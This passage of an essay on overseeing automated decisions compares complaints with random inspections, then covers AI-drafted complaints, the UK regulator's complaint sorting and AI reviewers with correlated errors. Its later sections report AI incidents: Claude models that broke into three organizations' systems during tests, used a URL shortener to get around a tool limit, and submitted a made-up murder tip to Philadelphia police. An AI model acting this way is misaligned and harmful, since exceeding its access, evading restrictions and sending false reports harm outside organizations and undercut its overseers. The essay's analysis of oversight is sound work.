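Complaints can also depend on each other in the opposite way. After a newspaper writes about a faulty system, hundreds of people may complain in a week, and the regulator would be wrong to conclude that the system had suddenly become worse.

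How much an overseer can learn from silence also depends on who is silent. Cameron and Gordon give the example of the civil engineers' association, which always gives America's roads and bridges a failing grade. If a group like that said nothing, it might be good news. Silence from a union that sees every rejection and objects to most of them would likewise be reassuring. But an overseer can learn almost nothing from the silence of applicants who don't know that software assessed them.

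### Who complains less

The calculations about silence so far have used a single alarm rate for everyone. The best evidence that rates differ comes from reports of fallen trees. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) studied more than 100,000 reports to New York City's parks department, which residents mostly make through the city's 311 hotline, and over 900,000 to two departments in Chicago in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*.

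Few reports from a neighborhood could mean that it has few fallen trees or that its residents rarely call. Liu and colleagues distinguished between the two by counting repeat reports. Since the first call shows that a problem exists, the rate of further calls before the city inspects it shows how quickly residents report problems. Suppose ten fallen branches in one neighborhood each wait ten days for an inspection after the first call, and residents make 20 more calls about them. That is 20 calls in 100 branch-days, or one per branch every five days, so a new branch probably lies there for about five days before anybody reports it.

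The researchers found that some neighborhoods report similar problems much faster than others. Residents of downtown Manhattan, for example, reported them about three times as fast as residents of Queens. In New York, reporting was faster where more people had degrees, incomes were higher, the population was denser and more of the residents were white. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) describes a later study by Agostini, Pierson and Garg that compared 9.6 million reports in the city with a million government inspection ratings. That study also found that higher-income neighborhoods report more.

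An AI-driven decision usually affects one person, so no neighbors would also report it. But many people may complain about the same fault, such as a credit agency matching unpaid bills to people by address alone. After the first complaint identifies the fault, a regulator could measure how quickly more complaints arrive from each area before the agency fixes it. The regulator would learn nothing this way about faults that nobody reports.

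People who complain less may also get worse decisions to begin with. Slough (2022), in *Squeaky Wheels and Inequality in Bureaucratic Service Provision*, had callers across Colombia ask local officials about two national anti-poverty programs. Callers who seemed lower class got substantially less information than those who seemed lower-middle class. The difference disappeared on tasks where politicians were unlikely to check the officials' work, which suggests that prejudice alone did not cause it. Slough argues that officials took more trouble over people they expected to complain. The callers never did complain, so this explanation rests on the difference appearing only where politicians were more likely to check.

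If Slough is right, an overseer can't compare complaints from two groups to judge how a program treats them. Officials may serve the group that complains readily so well that it has little to complain about, while the other group gets poor service but keeps quiet. Both groups would then send in a similar number of complaints.

Analyzed carefully, complaints can reveal a pattern that no individual could see. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares a group's share of the complaints with its share of everyone the system decided about. Suppose women are 40% of an employer's applicants but make 70% of the complaints, or 1.75 times their share of applicants. That may be because women are more willing to complain. But if they make at most 25% more complaints per wrongful rejection than applicants in general, the software must wrongly reject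 them at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4, times as often as the average applicant.

Dai and colleagues tested their method on US reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, taking the reports in the order they arrived. It flagged men aged 18 to 29 after between 34 and 111 reports, depending on the version of the test, and later studies confirmed that young men were most at risk. But the researchers already knew which side effect to look for, and an overseer of a new AI system might not know which harm to look for.

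The method can fail for groups that seldom complain. If software wrongs a group twice as often as average, but its members make half as many complaints per wrong, their share of the complaints will equal their share of the applicants, so nothing will look unusual. To detect the extra wrongs, the overseer needs to know the group's alarm rate.

### Measuring the alarm rate

An overseer can measure the alarm rate by comparing complaints with a random inspection of the same decisions. Suppose a lender refused 20,000 people, and complaints revealed 40 wrongful refusals. Inspectors then re-decide 2,000 of the files, chosen at random, and find 200 wrongful refusals, four of which had also drawn complaints.

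Of the 200 that the inspectors found, complaints had caught four, or 2%. Since the inspectors chose files at random, complaints probably caught about 2% of all the wrongful refusals. If 40 is 2% of the total, then the total is:

40 × 200 ÷ 4 = 2,000

Biologists use the same formula to estimate how many animals live in an area. They mark some, release them and count how many of the next catch carry a mark. The estimate depends heavily on the number of cases found in both sources, which is only four here. It would have been about 2,670 with three such cases and about 1,600 with five.

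A better calculation uses the number of files the inspectors sampled. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) starts with the cases that the first source found and uses the random sample only to estimate the rest. The inspectors found 196 wrongful refusals in a sample of about one in ten of the files that had not led to a valid complaint, so there are about 1,960 among all such files. Adding the 40 from complaints gives 2,000 again, but with a margin of error of only about 250 either way. The alarm rate is then between 1.8% and 2.3%.

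Doerfler and colleagues applied this to 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta. Routine hospital reports had identified 64 patients whose cancer had returned. A review of 200 randomly chosen patients found 31 such patients, including 12 the hospitals had already reported. The best estimate for the whole group was about 162 recurrences, with a plausible range of 130 to 204, so the hospitals had reported roughly 40% of them. A version of the older formula gave a similar estimate but a wider range, 120 to 263.

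The estimate for the lender depends on several assumptions:

- **The inspectors choose files without regard to complaints.** If they had favored files that people complained about, and the overlap had been 20, the simple formula would have given only 400 wrongful refusals and an alarm rate of 10%.
- **Both sources cover the same decisions.** A sample of refused applications says nothing about people who never saw the loan advertised.
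- **The overseer can match complaints to files.** Anonymous complaints make the overlap look too small and the total too large.
- **The inspectors recognize wrongful refusals when they see them.** The file alone would not reveal an error like the wrong phone bill.

*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends drawing the random sample only after voluntary reporting has closed, so that the sampling doesn't influence who comes forward. An inspector checking a lender's decisions would likewise wait until the deadline for complaints had passed. An earlier phone call from the inspector might prompt someone to complain, raising the complaint rate above what it would have been without the inspection.

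If the sample is large enough, the overseer can do the same calculation for each group and weight its complaints accordingly. One valid complaint represents about 100 wrongful refusals in a group with an alarm rate of 1%, and about ten in a group with a rate of 10%. New York's parks department is already using the estimates by Liu and colleagues to reduce the effects of unequal reporting on its work.

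### Why an overseer should use both

Suppose 80 of the lender's customers complained and 40 of them were right. An inspector would find errors in half of those 80 files, compared with a tenth of the files in the random sample. Complaints are therefore a good guide to where to look first, but an overseer that reviewed only complaints would miss 1,960 of the 2,000 wrongful refusals.

Some of those 1,960 may have the same cause as one of the 40, so inspectors should use complaints to choose part of what they inspect. After the complaint about the wrong phone bill, for example, an inspector could ask the credit agency for every bill it matched by address alone, a check the inspector might not have thought of otherwise.

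Random inspection covers the faults that produce no complaints. It also protects people in groups that rarely complain, and gives an operator less to gain from shifting errors onto them. In Slough's model, a politician's routine checks make officials work harder for everyone, while the extra checks that follow a complaint help only those who are likely to complain.

Inspections and complaints also make each other more useful. Random inspection gives the overseer an alarm rate, which it needs to interpret silence. It also helps the overseer check what informants say, which makes informants more truthful in Lupia and McCubbins's model. Complaints can show inspectors errors they failed to recognize. If a customer proves that a bill wasn't his after inspectors passed his file as correct, they know their error count is too low.

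Random inspection spends most of its time on files without errors, since nine out of ten turn out to be fine. Re-deciding 2,000 files at 20 minutes each would take about 670 hours. An overseer could reduce this work by measuring the alarm rate in one large sample for each type of system, rather than at every company every year, and using much smaller samples to check for high error rates elsewhere. But an alarm rate measured at a lender that explains its refusals won't apply to one that doesn't.

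Random inspections are hard to keep going when complaints increase. Each complainant is waiting for an answer, and a legislator may be asking about the case too, but nobody is waiting for the results of a random inspection. An overseer that decides each week what is most urgent will probably drop the inspections first, so it should set aside staff time for them at the start of the year.

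## Whether AI makes complaints or inspections cheaper

McCubbins and Schwartz expected legislators to prefer alarms partly because patrols took up so much staff time. AI could change how much work each method takes. People can now have a chatbot write their complaints, which saves them effort but can make more work for whoever reads the complaints. An overseer can also use software to review far more decisions than its staff could read, although the software makes mistakes too.

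### Complaints written with AI

The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. In *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints*, its chief operating officer, Harris (2026), reports a clear rise over the past year in consumers using AI to draft complaints or to write to the service. In a small sample of cases, AI seemed to have written or helped heavily with up to a third of the replies to the service's initial assessments. Harris gives no figure for complaints as a whole.

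AI can help people who struggle with English or with writing to explain what happened, and a clear complaint saves the caseworker time. But Harris also describes long, confused submissions that cite invented laws and past decisions, which staff have to check. The worst come from claims companies and lawyers, some of whom have answered a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages, full of errors, while charging their clients significant fees. Harris says AI-written complaints are not yet a major operational problem for the sector.

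Fire-alarm oversight was supposed to save the overseer time because the complainant did most of the work. Suppose a complaint used to take a consumer three hours to write and a caseworker one hour to check. With a chatbot, the consumer spends ten minutes writing it, but the caseworker spends two hours checking it because each legal citation might be false. The total time falls by almost half, but the overseer's time doubles. A long complaint also no longer shows that the sender cared enough to spend hours writing it.

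A chatbot can help with some of the other things an alarm requires. Someone who pastes in a refusal letter might learn that the reasons look weak, or get a draft request for the data behind the decision. But a chatbot can't help in this way if the person doesn't know there was a decision.

Harris adds that complaints about financial firms' own use of AI remain low, although firms are adopting it rapidly. This could mean that firms use it well, or that customers don't recognise its mistakes. Many firms are starting to use AI to sort and route customers' cases, and Harris warns that such systems might filter out complex cases or miss signs that a customer is vulnerable. A customer whose case went to the wrong queue would probably just think the bank was slow.

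### How the Information Commissioner sorts complaints

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) already gets more complaints than it can investigate thoroughly. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* reports that the ICO received nearly 40,000 in 2025, slightly above the average of about 37,000 a year implied by its six-year total of more than 220,000. In a foreword explaining why the ICO changed its approach, the commissioner cites record demand and "the same finite resources", and doesn't mention AI.

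In its consultation on the change, the ICO (2025) said it had generally assigned complaints in date order, with no dedicated team or consistent criteria for identifying serious ones. So a complaint about a problem affecting thousands of people could wait behind a minor dispute.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) *Data protection framework*, published on 5 February 2026, lists the criteria staff use to sort each complaint when it arrives. Staff consider how much harm the problem caused, how many people it affected, whether any of them need extra support (children, for example), and whether people had a real choice about giving the organization their data. They also consider the ICO's own priorities. If a complaint doesn't seem to need a closer look, the ICO may record it "for information purposes" without contacting the organization. Complainants can ask for a review.

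Two campaign groups, the Good Law Project and Open Rights Group, have threatened legal action. They argue that the law requires the ICO to investigate complaints, not just sort them, and that complaints about low or moderate harm will be filed without investigation. People would then have to put up with the breach or pay to go to court. The groups also point out that the ICO has issued fewer than seven fines a year on average, less than one for every 5,000 complaints. But the ICO can also get an organization to correct someone's data or hand it over, so fines aren't the only result that matters.

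The ICO told the groups that its initial sorting legally counts as an investigation and that it has "exclusive discretion" over its resources. Some people who answered the consultation had raised similar worries, especially about children. In *The overall approach*, the ICO replied that it would investigate every complaint "to the extent appropriate".

The ICO could not look closely at every complaint, whatever a court decides about the word "investigation". If each complaint took a case officer ten hours, 40,000 complaints would need about 200 full-time staff. Sorting complaints by harm is better than sorting by date for the people with the most serious cases, but it works less well for patterns that no single complainant can see. A woman whom software rejected for one payroll job may seem to have suffered only moderate harm, and she can't tell the ICO that the same thing happened to 99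 others.

The ICO hopes to catch such patterns by counting complaints about each organization. MLex's *Data complaints affecting children, large groups prioritized in new UK framework* (2026) summarizes a July update under which the regulator will review any organization that draws 12 complaints in a month, though it won't necessarily take action. If 1 in 50 wronged people complains to the ICO, 12 complaints mean about 600 people were wronged that month. A big bank could reach the 12-complaint threshold without doing anything unusual, while a mid-sized employer might never reach it, however unfair its software.

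The count could also miss a faulty product that many organizations use. The 156 employers that used pymetrics could each have drawn one complaint in the same month, and none would have come near 12. The ICO would notice only if someone grouped the complaints by software supplier, and most applicants couldn't name the supplier.

AI may also make complaints harder to sort. The ICO publishes its sorting criteria, so a chatbot can write any complaint to fit them. If every complaint describes severe harm to a vulnerable person, the descriptions will no longer help staff choose between complaints.

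Sometimes the operator already holds better evidence than the regulator. The UK Home Office's electronic visa system has shown some people the wrong immigration status. Computer Weekly reports that the public sent the department 116,011 enquiries about the system between April and October 2025, and that 81,461 of them concerned errors that needed fixing. In April 2026, digital rights groups were still accusing the Information Commissioner's Office of delaying its decision on a formal investigation. A regulator could ask a large operator for its complaint records at very little cost, without waiting for people to complain a second time.

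### Reviewing decisions with software

An inspector can have software judge the same CV as often as they like, changing one detail each time. They can rarely ask this of a human recruiter, who will remember the CV. In the payroll example, where the software rejected 300 women and 200 men, an inspector could remove the employment gaps from all 1,000 CVs and run them again. If the software then rejected 210 women and 185 men, the difference between the groups would fall from 100 to 25, so the gaps would account for about three-quarters of it. No rejected applicant could have found this out, but an inspector might do so in an afternoon.

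The inspector needs the version of the software that made the original decisions, and may need to run each case several times. Park's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of a report by the AI company Anthropic, explains that a language model handles the same task slightly differently each time. The company therefore runs each of its test tasks hundreds or thousands of times, which also helps it catch rare behavior. If a model rejected an applicant whom it would reject in only four runs out of ten, a single rerun might reject the applicant again, and the inspector would not see that most runs have a different result.

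AI can also review records that would take people far too long to read. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched for more cases in about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model did during a task. A first scan found signs of internet access, such as web addresses, in 9.2 million of them (about 2%), and the company used Claude to review those.

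People reading those 9.2 million transcripts at 20 minutes each would have needed about three million hours, or a year's work for roughly 1,500 staff. The review found the incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others that were as serious.

In an earlier search, Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, about 141,000 of them, but the agent missed a set that also involved internet access. Gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, helped the company discover the omission in August. The missing set contained a fourth break-in. A reviewer can't find a fault in records that it never receives, and New York's auditors had the same problem with incomplete lists of AI systems.

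Software can also check an action before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated classifier that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. A lender could similarly hold back any refusal where a second model's result differs until an employee has read the file. A complaint can't prevent a wrongful refusal because it comes afterwards.

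Anthropic was inspecting its own systems and already had the records. A regulator would first have to obtain them from each operator, in a form its tools could read, and trust that they were complete. It would also have to run its own reviewing software, because relying on a summary from the operator's software would effectively let the operator inspect itself.

The number of decisions is growing too. This makes little difference to estimating an error rate, because the sample an overseer needs hardly depends on the total. It matters much more for finding rare faults or correcting every wrongful decision, because the overseer then has to search all the decisions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, warn of "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene". They also expect AI agents to deal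 increasingly with other organizations' agents, which they expect to cause some failures that no single organization can control. If a bank's agent gets a score from a credit agency's agent, each company's log may contain only its own part of the decision, and an inspector would need both logs.

### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

A model that reviews another model's decisions may get the same cases wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of 349 models in one set of test results and 71 in another, as well as 20 models' errors in rating résumés. Models often gave the same wrong answer. Two of Meta's Llama models, one built on the other, agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

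A reviewer bought from a different company may still make the same mistakes. In one study, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all the questions. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. They also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so an overseer that chose the best available reviewer might get one that shares more of the operator's blind spots. That reviewer would probably make fewer mistakes overall, though, which could outweigh the overlap.

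An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), looked at 160 multiple-choice questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. Each question had nine wrong options, and if the models had picked among them at random, about 23% would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share varied roughly evenly between 23% and 100%, which implies an average of about 60%. Today's models would get many of those questions right, but models that learn from similar data could still share the mistakes that remain.

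Both studies measure how often models agree when both are wrong. An overseer of yes-or-no decisions needs to know how often both models are wrong about the same person, so these figures don't directly show how many bad decisions a reviewing model would miss. Suppose a lender's software gets 1,000 of 10,000 decisions wrong, the reviewing model would also get 1,000 wrong, and the overseer flags every case on which the two disagree.

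| | If their errors are unrelated | If the reviewer repeats 60% of the lender's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions flagged | 900 | 400 |
| Correct decisions flagged | 900 | 400 |
| Wrong decisions missed | 100 | 600 |

Staff who checked only the flagged cases would find that half were real errors at both lenders, so they couldn't tell that the reviewer was missing six times as many errors at one as at the other. The lender with 600 hidden errors would look better, because it had fewer flags.

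The overseer can check whether the two models share mistakes by having people re-decide a random sample of the cases that the reviewing model didn't flag. A sample of 300 would contain about 20 errors if the models shared their mistakes, and about four if they didn't. AI therefore reduces the need for human inspection but doesn't remove it.

Many useful checks don't require a second model's judgment. Comparing rejection rates between men and women takes only arithmetic, and a short program can check whether the dates on a CV match those the hiring software recorded. It makes sense to do these checks first because they are cheap to run and can't repeat a language model's errors in interpretation.

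### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a police tip form. The company had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and left the name and contact fields empty.

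The false tip could have led to a decision about a person if detectives had gone looking for somebody on that street, but it was not itself such a decision, as a loan refusal is. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the police said that the tip was marked as spam and never reached homicide investigators, but they didn't explain why. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives a slightly different account, in which the tip entered police records and only the email announcing it went to spam.

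Nobody outside Anthropic raised an alarm, and the department learned about the tip only when the company told it in October. Even a detective who had read the message in July would have struggled to report the problem, because it looked like a note from a hesitant witness and gave no sign that an AI company was responsible. A careful reader might have noticed that the message mentioned "the description" although the website gave none, but would more likely have suspected a prank than a software test.

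The spam filter may have spared investigators a false lead, but it also made the police less likely to discover that an AI system was sending such leads. Overseers that receive many AI-written complaints will be tempted to filter them too. If they do, someone should regularly read a random sample of what the filter discards.

*Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three organizations that Claude models broke into during the earlier cybersecurity tests had not noticed. The operator of da.gd, a service that shortens web addresses, did report that Claude models were using it to get around a limit in one of their tools, but Anthropic had already found that behavior internally.

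Anthropic found the police tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and Novaknown reports that it was in the company's own test logs. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the tip on 9 October, along with other cases of models submitting forms they shouldn't have, exploiting flaws in websites and getting around restrictions. According to Park, the company found most of these cases through a review of test transcripts that began in July. The company started with cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access, then moved on to tests with deliberate internet access, and only later looked for less serious behavior.

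The false tip was already more than seven weeks old when Anthropic published the results of its scan of 481 million transcripts on 9 September. The order of the search helps to explain the delay, because that scan looked for incidents as serious as the break-ins, and a model can submit a tip through a public form without breaking into anything. An inspection can cover a very large number of records and still miss a kind of problem it wasn't designed to find.

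The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". They say Anthropic told them on 7 October. According to the company's report, it told them on 8 October, as soon as its technical review was complete. Anthropic had found the tip about ten days earlier, so most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew about it.

In this case inspection worked better than waiting for an alarm, because the logs showed what the police could not see. But the operator did the inspecting and decided what to search for and how much to publish. It did not name the organizations involved, partly at their request. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce welcomed the voluntary disclosure but said it underscored the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification", according to Bot Mutiny.

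Philadelphia's police can't search Anthropic's logs, but a regulator with the right powers could require the company to search them on a schedule. A weekly search for every form that a model had submitted to a government website might have found the tip within days.
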